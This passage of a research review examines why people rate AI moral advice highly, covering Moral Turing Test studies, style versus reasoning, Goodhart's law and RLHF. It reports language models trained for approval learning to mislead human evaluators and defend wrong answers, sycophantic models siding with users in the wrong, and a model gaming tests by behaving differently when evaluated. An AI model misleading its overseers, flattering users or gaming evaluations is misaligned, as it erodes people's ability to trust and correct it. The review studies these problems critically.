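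The survey can show which perceptions go together, and it can count against a theory that predicts a link where there is none, but it cannot show which perception comes first. Liew and colleagues interpret their results as meaning that people see a chatbot as moral only after they see it as an agent. Yet the same people answered all the questions at one sitting, and those who already thought chatbots were moral might have concluded that chatbots must make their own decisions. General enthusiasm for AI might also raise every rating. Adding trust in AI and religiosity to the model hardly changed the results, which makes some explanations of that sort less likely but doesn't establish which perception came first.

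People may not form these impressions in any fixed order. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks found mixed evidence that people meeting a humanoid robot for the first time judge its mind, morality and trustworthiness together, as a mental shortcut.

The measure of anthropomorphism is another weakness. Liew and colleagues dropped two of its five items because they fitted poorly with the rest, including one on whether chatbots "communicate in a humanlike manner". The remaining three measured whether chatbots feel natural to interact with, seem attentive and respond in a lifelike way. Unsurprisingly, the scale overlapped heavily with animacy, with an estimated correlation of 0.89, so it's hard to say which of the two makes chatbots seem more like moral agents.

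Even with a perfect measure, a designer would not know what to build, because "seems human-like" is a perception that many different features could produce. To identify those features, researchers would have to give people real conversations with chatbots that differed in one feature, then measure perceived agency and morality separately. To test the proposed order, they would also have to change perceived agency by itself and see whether perceived morality changed as a result.

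### Which cues say anything about conduct?

A cue is evidence of good conduct if well-behaved systems show it more often than badly behaved ones. None of these studies tested that, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on what it takes to produce each cue. The table also includes an influence from outside the system. Manoli and colleagues found that people judge all AIs for the actions of one, so a chatbot can lose moral standing because a different one misbehaved.

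| Cue | Effect on what people attribute | Information about how the system will behave |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | More human-like (Kadambi and colleagues); little effect on moral agency by itself (Dolan) | Very little. One line of instructions can produce it. |
| Cognitive empathy | More human-like (Kadambi and colleagues) | Some. The system has to work out what the user feels, though it could use that to help or to manipulate. |
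| Affective empathy | More human-like (Kadambi and colleagues) | Very little. Saying that one shares a feeling is easy. |
| Presentation as a companion | More mental capacities (Chen and colleagues) | None. The system is the same. |
| Presentation as a machine or tool | No change in mental capacities (Chen and colleagues) | None, for the same reason. |
| High intelligence | More moral understanding and motivation (Myers and Everett) | Some about what the system can understand and do, but little about its goals. |
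| Tone that suits the stakes | More moral agency or moral emotion, depending on the case (Dolan) | A little, if the system chose the tone itself, since it must have recognised the stakes. None if someone scripted it. |
| Lifelike, responsive conversation | Linked with more agency and, through it, slightly more morality (Liew and colleagues) | Very little. |
| Likeability | Linked with more morality (Liew and colleagues) | Little, and it misleads when the system is pleasant because it agrees with everything. |
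| Unpredictability | More human characteristics (Waytz and colleagues) | Some, but it counts against the system, because users can't rely on what it will do next. |
| A lonely user | More human characteristics (Live Science) | None. It is a fact about the user. |
| Misconduct by another AI | Harsher judgement of AIs in general (Manoli and colleagues) | Some if the two share a model or a developer, otherwise little. |

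## When people rate an AI's moral reasoning highly, what are they rating?

The studies of cues mostly asked people what they thought of a machine. Other researchers show people a piece of moral reasoning, often without naming its author, and ask how good it is. LLMs have done well in such tests since 2023. But someone who prefers an LLM's answer may like its reasons, its conclusion or just its wording, and it is hard to tell which from the tests so far.

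### The Moral Turing Test

In a standard Turing test, a judge questions a human and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which limits the questions to morality. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a human would, because the judge could then tell it was the machine. They therefore also suggested a comparative version, which the machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the human's.

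Both versions depend on the judge. A judge who mistakes eloquence for good sense will pass an eloquent machine, and the test won't reveal the mistake. The comparative version also depends on which human the machine has to match.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified form of both versions, neither of which had been systematically tried before, as far as the researchers knew. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a student. The student passages were the best of those written by 68 undergraduates on an introductory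 philosophy course, whereas the researchers kept GPT-4's first answer each time.

For each pair, participants picked the better passage on ten qualities or said they had no preference. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs where a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number where they chose the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
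| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 (not significant) |

There was no significant difference on the remaining two qualities, bias and emotion. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but its lead was more than twice as large for intelligence as for virtue. Its average lead for virtue was close to one pair, which is the lead it would get from a participant who found GPT-4 more virtuous in four pairs, the student in three, and neither in the other three.

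These participants did not know that a computer had written any of the text. When the researchers asked who they thought the authors were, 153 said undergraduates and only seven suspected an AI. So when people said that GPT-4's author was the better person, nearly all of them thought they were judging a human. The result is about GPT-4's prose and doesn't show that people attribute much moral agency to GPT-4. The same participants thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence, with an average rating of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

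Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. GPT-4 failed this part, since 80% of participants correctly identified its passage in more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that the higher quality of its answers may have helped participants identify them. Participants most often cited word choice and length (70% each), although they gave these reasons after guessing.

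### GPT-4 against a professional ethicist

Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a study set a fairly low standard, so later researchers turned to "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher on several qualities, including trustworthiness and correctness.

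GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Their own study at the Wharton School avoids this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to make a difference in style less likely to decide the result.

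Their pilot study, in autumn 2023, included 100 people recruited online, 69 Wharton business students, and 17 experts (academics and clergy). None of them knew who had written which reply. Some rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, and GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. Others saw both replies to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall: 59.6% for the online participants, 55.5% for the experts, and 51.3% for the business students. Of the three groups, only the online participants differed significantly from an even split.

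The expert result is the most interesting because people trained in ethics should be harder to impress with fine phrases. Only 11 experts made these direct choices, however, so the estimate is compatible with experts choosing GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time. It provides no evidence that they preferred Appiah's advice, but a real preference could easily go undetected in a group this small.

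Meincke and colleagues define the "quality" of the AI's advice as how useful participants found it. That definition is easily lost in retelling. Scientific American, for example, reported that two studies had concluded that LLM advice was at least as good as Appiah's. It also quoted the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who considers the moral reasoning of LLMs "way better" than the average human's. Hagendorff may be right, but ratings of usefulness can't establish it, because people can find a reply useful simply because it permits what they already want to do. The man who hoped to halve his mother's tablets would probably have found the permissive reply very useful for that reason.

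### Before and after seeing the advice

The main Wharton study tested whether people would accept moral advice from an AI. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups and showed each person five of the same dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
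| Both replies, with the sources named | Which reply was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both replies, with the sources hidden | Which reply was more useful | 53.7% |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) presents as its main lesson that people feel more positive about AI's ethical advice once they see how good it can be. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% seems to support this, but the two groups answered different questions. The first said whom they would like to hear from, and the second said which text was more useful. A person can find a chatbot's reply more useful and still prefer to take a moral problem to a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may account for some of the rise.

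The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner, because both answered the same question about the same replies. Naming the sources reduced the share choosing the AI by about seven percentage points. Because the labels revealed both sources at once, the drop could mean that people mark advice down for coming from an AI or mark it up for coming from a *New York Times* expert.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who saw the AI's reply chose the AI less often than people who saw only the dilemma. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One, for instance, was about moving beach gear that someone had left unattended. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. People seem to notice when a well-written reply fails to answer the question, although the researchers found this pattern only by looking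 through the results afterwards.

### The case that style explains the ratings

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a November 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, argues that GPT-4's apparent moral superiority comes from its writing style.

Some features of the original study make this plausible. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, about a quarter longer than the students' 324. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but left the rest of the wording alone. LLMs also have a recognisable style. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found differences in grammar and rhetoric between LLM and human writing that persist in larger models. The differences are greater in models given extra training to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use.

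The passages about the armed robbery show how hard it is to separate style from substance. Both condemn the robber. The student wrote that the man hurt somebody innocent, had bad intentions from the start, and robbed a "hard-working person", although nothing in the scenario says the victim works hard. GPT-4 wrote that the threat violates "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs continues a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's passage is better in substance because it names a right, considers the consequences and invents nothing about the victim, but it also sounds like a textbook. A participant could prefer it for either reason and give the same rating.

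Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. Some stylistic advantages also make advice better. A clear reply is more useful than a muddled one with the same content, and a frightened person may take in a kind reply more easily than a blunt one. The worry is wording that makes a reply seem wiser without making it clearer or more helpful.

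### What happens when AI answers look human

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, changed the style directly. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The rest were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification.

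Another 230 people read roughly 45 answers each. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, with a small bonus for every correct guess. They also said whether they agreed with the answer's verdict and with its justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. The newer model's answers were, if anything, easier to spot, perhaps because they were more pedantic and kept repeating the wording of the question.

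Participants agreed more with the human answers in the scenarios without moral content, and about equally with both in the impersonal dilemmas. In the personal dilemmas they agreed more with the AI answers, though this preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003. Yet Garcia and colleagues also found that participants agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written. Many people therefore agreed with an AI's answer while thinking a human had written it.

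Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, humans, over machines. The causation could also run the other way, because each participant judged both the source and the content of the same answer. Somebody who found a justification cold or silly might have concluded that a machine wrote it. The Wharton result is better evidence that labels matter, because participants were randomly assigned to see them.

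To test the effect of style, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 real human answers as examples and had it rewrite the davinci-002 answers in simple language with occasional spelling mistakes. Correct guesses fell below 60%, though they stayed above chance. In the personal dilemmas, people showed no preference between the AI and human answers. This looks like good evidence that the earlier preference depended on style, but there are two problems with it.

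The rewriting probably removed some of the reasoning. The instructions were to keep the same meaning and ideas but summarize them in one or two short sentences under 120 characters, less than a third of the average length of GPT-4's passages in the study by Aharoni and colleagues. An argument with three considerations is unlikely to fit in that space, so people may have liked the rewritten answers less because they contained fewer reasons.

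The other problem is that there may not have been much preference for the rewriting to remove. People clearly preferred davinci-003's answers in the personal dilemmas, but those answers were not rewritten. The preference for davinci-002's answers, which were rewritten, had not reached significance even beforehand.

Another of Garcia and colleagues' results counts against a simple stylistic explanation. People were more likely to suspect that an AI had written an answer if it was longer, had no typos or avoided the first person. But length and typos did not predict whether people agreed with an answer, and use of the first person predicted agreement only among the rewritten answers. Certain content words did predict agreement. People tended to disagree with justifications containing words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue several,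 and to agree with those containing "murder".

This suggests the verdict may matter more than the reasoning or the style. In the personal dilemmas, davinci-003 approved of sacrificing someone less often than the human respondents did. If most raters also disapproved, they may have agreed with davinci-003 because it gave the answer they already favoured. Garcia and colleagues did not classify the arguments by type, which they say makes it hard to separate moral agreement from the effects of language.

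### Are the answers better, or do they only sound better?

LLMs may give better moral answers than many people do, and people may also rate those answers highly partly for other reasons. Comparing GPT-4's human opponents doesn't show whether raters reward polish or good reasoning. GPT-4 clearly beat the undergraduates, but in the Wharton studies it was roughly level with Appiah. We would expect this in either case, since Appiah writes much better than the average student and presumably reasons better too.

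The Wharton studies are nevertheless the hardest to explain by style alone. Unlike the undergraduates, Appiah is a professional writer, and GPT-4 had one of his replies to copy. For style alone to explain the results, GPT-4 would have to write at least as attractively as Appiah while reasoning worse, and even the experts would have to miss the difference in reasoning. This is possible, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

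In live conversations, AI and human advisers also differ in effort. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. In the chat logs, the chatbots shared more facts, and they more often stated opinions and justified their recommendations. These differences in substance may partly explain the ratings. But participants also found the chatbots more sycophantic, so people can rate an adviser as trustworthy while noticing that it flatters them. The advice made no difference to donations, although *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) indicates that people sometimes follow an AI's advice.

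The blind comparisons used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer models may well reason better about moral questions, and Garcia and colleagues say their results should be tested again on recent systems. But newer models may also write more persuasively, in which case a higher rating would be no easier to interpret than before.

### A study that could tell them apart

The most direct test would vary the reasons and the wording separately. Researchers would take a human's answer and an LLM's answer to the same dilemma and rewrite each in the other's style, giving four versions including the originals. Suppose the LLM is better at both reasoning and polish. Its reasons in the human's style should then get higher ratings than the human's reasons in the LLM's style if raters respond to reasoning, and lower ratings if they respond to polish.

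| Version | Rating if only the reasons matter | Rating if only the wording matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human's reasons, human's wording | Lower | Lower |
| Human's reasons, LLM's wording | Lower | Higher |
| LLM's reasons, human's wording | Higher | Lower |
| LLM's reasons, LLM's wording | Higher | Higher |

An ordinary comparison between a human and an LLM uses only the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Garcia and colleagues added a rough form of the third row, but did not give the human answers an LLM's polish. Comparing all four rows would also show whether polish and the quality of the argument both matter, and whether polish helps a good argument more than a bad one.

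The rewriting would have to leave the reasons intact. Independent readers could list the considerations in each answer before and after rewriting, and the researchers could discard any rewrite that dropped or added a consideration. The answers should also reach the same verdict, so that raters can't just reward the one they agree with. The recommendation did affect ratings in the experiment Dolan describes.

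Researchers should also attach "AI" or "human" to each answer at random, sometimes falsely, and tell participants afterwards. This would let them measure the effect of the label by itself. They need many answers from each source, too. Aharoni and colleagues used only one GPT-4 answer per scenario, which may not have been typical.

Even this design would show only why people prefer an answer, not whether they are right to prefer it. Testing that requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters. Agreement with ordinary human opinion is a common measure but a poor one. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Experts could instead score the answers against considerations they had agreed on beforehand.

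A simpler check is to plant a mistake. Researchers could take a good reply to the man with the dizzy mother, one that asks which drug she takes and tells him to ring the pharmacist before changing anything, and write a second version that is just as warm and fluent but leaves out the question and the warning. If raters gave both versions the same score, the score would be useless for choosing a chatbot to answer such questions, even if the average reply were good.

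## What happens when a system is trained or selected to seem moral?

A score that fails to reflect a planted mistake does little damage while it is only used to describe what people think. But when a developer uses it to choose between models or to train one, the developer gets more of whatever raises the score, including mistakes that raters overlook.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

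The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Picking the highest score on an inexact measure means partly selecting for the measure's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't usually be the best players. Likewise, the chatbot with the highest morality rating may be morally better than average, but it is probably also more charming than average.

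Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases where a measure is no longer related to its target in the usual way. A sentence of concern in an ordinary reply may be a sign that the reply takes the person's situation into account, but it may no longer be a sign of this once a model has been heavily trained to sound concerned.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who alters grades. A product team does this when it raises a trust score by adding a reassuring sentence about data security. Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals. If hospitals chose chatbots by their moral ratings, vendors would tune their chatbots to the ratings, and a model that behaved differently when tested could inflate its rating without the vendor's help.

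Optimizing a measure too hard can either waste effort or make things worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are not too rare.

### From comparing replies to changing the model

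Developers often train LLMs by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics of each step.

After raters have picked the better reply in many pairs, the developer fits a reward model, which predicts their choices by giving each reply a number called a reward. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where d is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's is one point higher, it is 73%.

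The developer then trains the LLM to give replies that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each reply by e<sup>βr</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards.

The two replies about the blood-pressure tablets can illustrate this effect with invented numbers. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the caring reply that never asks which drug the mother takes, so its reward is one point higher. Before training, the LLM gives that reply 20% of the time and the short, safe one 80% of the time. With β at 1, the caring reply's share rises to 40%. At 3 it is 83%. At 5 it is 97%, so the LLM almost never gives the safe reply, even though 27% of raters preferred it.

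Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e<sup>βr</sup> among the original model's replies, where r is a reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies. When β is small, training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if replies that agree get a higher average reward than replies that correct it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

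In the proof, a few rare replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the drift as β grows, so a trial run at low β might look safe when the full training is not. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has very little of this agreement to amplify.

Asking more raters doesn't necessarily help. Developers often check rating quality by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and checking for agreement will not remove that bias. If all the raters are in a hurry, they may all miss the question about the drug.

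### A worked example: the best of 16

The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each candidate reply has a true moral quality T and a persuasive style S. Both are standard normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters see only a mixture of the two:

P = 0.6T + 0.8S

A developer generates 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest P. The effect on T depends on r, which from here on is the correlation between quality and style among the candidates.

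The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The covariance of T with P is 0.6 + 0.8r, and the variance of P is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.96r, or 1 + 0.96r. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

1.77 × (0.6 + 0.8r) / √(1 + 0.96r)

| Correlation between quality and style | Change in rating P | Change in style S | Change in true quality T |
|---|---|---|---|
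| 0 | +1.77 | +1.41 | +1.06 |
| −0.5 | +1.27 | +1.22 | +0.49 |
| −0.9 | +0.65 | +1.25 | −0.57 |

The rating rises in all three rows, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see three successes. The first row shows a real gain, although choosing directly by T would have gained 1.77. In the last row, the winner is worse than a candidate picked at random.

The square root is always positive, so selection lowers expected quality exactly when 0.6 + 0.8r is below zero, or r is below −0.75. If raters put weight a on quality and b on style, the threshold is −a/b. Since a correlation can't go below −1, selection can lower expected quality in this model only if raters weigh style more heavily than quality. With weights of 0.3 on quality and 0.95 on style, a correlation below about −0.32 would be enough.

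More candidates make the effect larger without changing its direction. Choosing from 1,000 instead of 16 raises the 1.77 to 3.24 and the loss in the last row from 0.57 to 1.05. Preference training with P as the reward works in the same direction, shifting T by β(0.6 + 0.8r) in this model.

A correlation of −0.75 is very strong, and there seems to be no published estimate for moral advice. The correlation between quality and style could be strongly negative when the user hopes to hear something false or unwise, because the most pleasing reply is then wrong and a good one has to disappoint. An average over all of a chatbot's conversations would hide this, and might show no conflict between quality and style at all.

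### Approval without correctness

Most of the evidence on moral appearance is indirect because it comes from models trained for approval or warmth, not for a high score on a scale like Banks's. In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) used questions with known answers, which let them measure approval and correctness separately.

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the first against reward models built from human judgements. They rewarded the second when its programs passed two simple tests, a stand-in for the way people check code. New evaluators, who didn't know which version they were seeing, then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

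Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't putting in less effort.

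The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, inventing more convincing evidence and no longer contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. One faulty program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

The models were small by today's standards, and nobody asked them about morality. But the experiment shows that the problem can arise from an ordinary training procedure with no intention to deceive. Wen and colleagues could detect it only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to give approved moral advice usually has no such answers, and might mistake rising approval for progress.

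### Models trained to be warm

In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth was the cue that most clearly made chatbots seem human. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when developers train for warmth. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

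On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals across tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On the medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. This roughly fits the worry raised by the worked example, since a pleasing answer is most likely to differ from a correct one in these conversations.

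Standard checks would have missed much of this. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

To test whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced a smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

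Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and added a comparison with models trained on ChatGPT's original replies, with no change of tone. The table shows how each kind of training changed the models' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, original tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
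|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and for DeepSeek it did more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

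This is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. In the first study, GPT-4o rewrote replies to make them cold, whereas Shi and colleagues trained their comparison models to imitate ChatGPT's original answers, using nearly ten times as many conversations. Imitating an older chatbot might by itself make a newer model worse. Their sycophancy test also could hardly have shown any harm from warmth, because Llama avoided sycophantic answers only 3.7% of the time before training.

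Shi and colleagues' follow-up suggests that training for warmth does reduce honesty. They built a smaller training set whose subjects matched the tests, and made two versions from the same prompts. One was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm when a user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. On the honesty test, uniform warmth lowered the scores of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. With the varied tone, the changes were −0.08, +0.20 and −0.06. The test has only 125 questions, so the difference between the two versions for DeepSeek could be chance, but the other two differences are hard to attribute to chance. They also trained models directly on an empathy score, which weakened factual recall and honesty too.

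Warmth therefore probably explains less of the general loss of accuracy than Ibrahim and colleagues suggested. It still looks like a risk when a model is under pressure to be dishonest, and varying the tone with the task seems to reduce that risk.

### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

Most tests of sycophancy, including these, use questions with a right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a version closer to moral advice, in which a model approves of the user's conduct rather than a factual claim.

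The researchers first tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

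Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't endorse their actions. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Effect of sycophancy |
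|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Willingness to make amends fell more in the two experiments with imagined conflicts (28% and 21%) than in the live chats (10%). Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those given unsycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

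The integrity rating matters most here because it is close to the morality half of Banks's scale. People saw more integrity in a model that told them they had done nothing wrong, and some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer who selected models by that rating would therefore be selecting for flattery.

Nobody checked who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some of these participants may have done nothing wrong, and their lower willingness to apologise wasn't necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because they came from posts where the community had blamed the writer. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people giving a model lower ratings because it criticised them.

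A machine-like reply affected people's judgement of the conflict about as much as a friendly one. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

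The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment separating their effects.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' positive response, despite the testers' concerns. It later called that the wrong decision.

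OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it would do less for someone who never finds out that the advice was bad, or for the friend who never got an apology.

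### Do principles, model judges and outcome checks solve it?

Developers can fairly reply that user approval is now only one part of training. They also train models on written principles, use other models to judge the results, and check outcomes, such as whether a program runs.

Outcome checks help most. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct instead of whether people approved of them, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. In the worked example, this means measuring T directly. There is no answer key for whether someone should forgive a brother, but parts of many moral questions can be checked. For example, a developer can check whether a reply about medication asks which drug it is.

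Written principles help only if they carry enough weight in training. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and adherence to it was one factor the company considered when choosing rewards, but the GPT-4o update was still sycophantic. A model trained on a mix of good and bad reward signals will still exploit the bad ones if that is easier.

Model judges cost less than human judges and don't tire, but they seem to share some of the human bias toward style. Wen and colleagues trained their models for the reading task only against reward models, never against the human evaluators, yet the models became better at convincing the evaluators. The reward models and the people must have had some of the same weaknesses. Shi and colleagues trained new automatic measures of empathy because, they argue, existing ones often rely on superficial warmth. A judge built on one of the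 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested might also fail to penalize a reply that sided with a user who had behaved badly, although judging somebody else's conversation is a different task from answering a user.

The question the judge is asked probably matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues used a model to classify thousands of replies, and its classifications agreed with human ones well enough to be useful. But they asked it the narrow question of whether each reply explicitly affirmed the user's action. Asking which of two replies is more ethical leaves much more room for style to influence the answer.

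Other remedies target sycophancy directly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse, while changing the trained model as little as possible. Their measure of agreement doesn't depend on whether the user is right, so the method requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief. This is feasible when the belief is about a settled fact, such as the shape of the Earth, but much harder when it is about a family quarrel.

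A model can also learn to resist its users too much. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model against sycophancy can weaken its ability to change its mind for good reasons. Suppose the man with the dizzy mother later says that her doctor has checked the prescription and told him to halve the dose. A good chatbot would help him do it safely, but one that had merely learned to disagree might keep telling him not to.

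## Do people trust an AI that seems moral more than they should?

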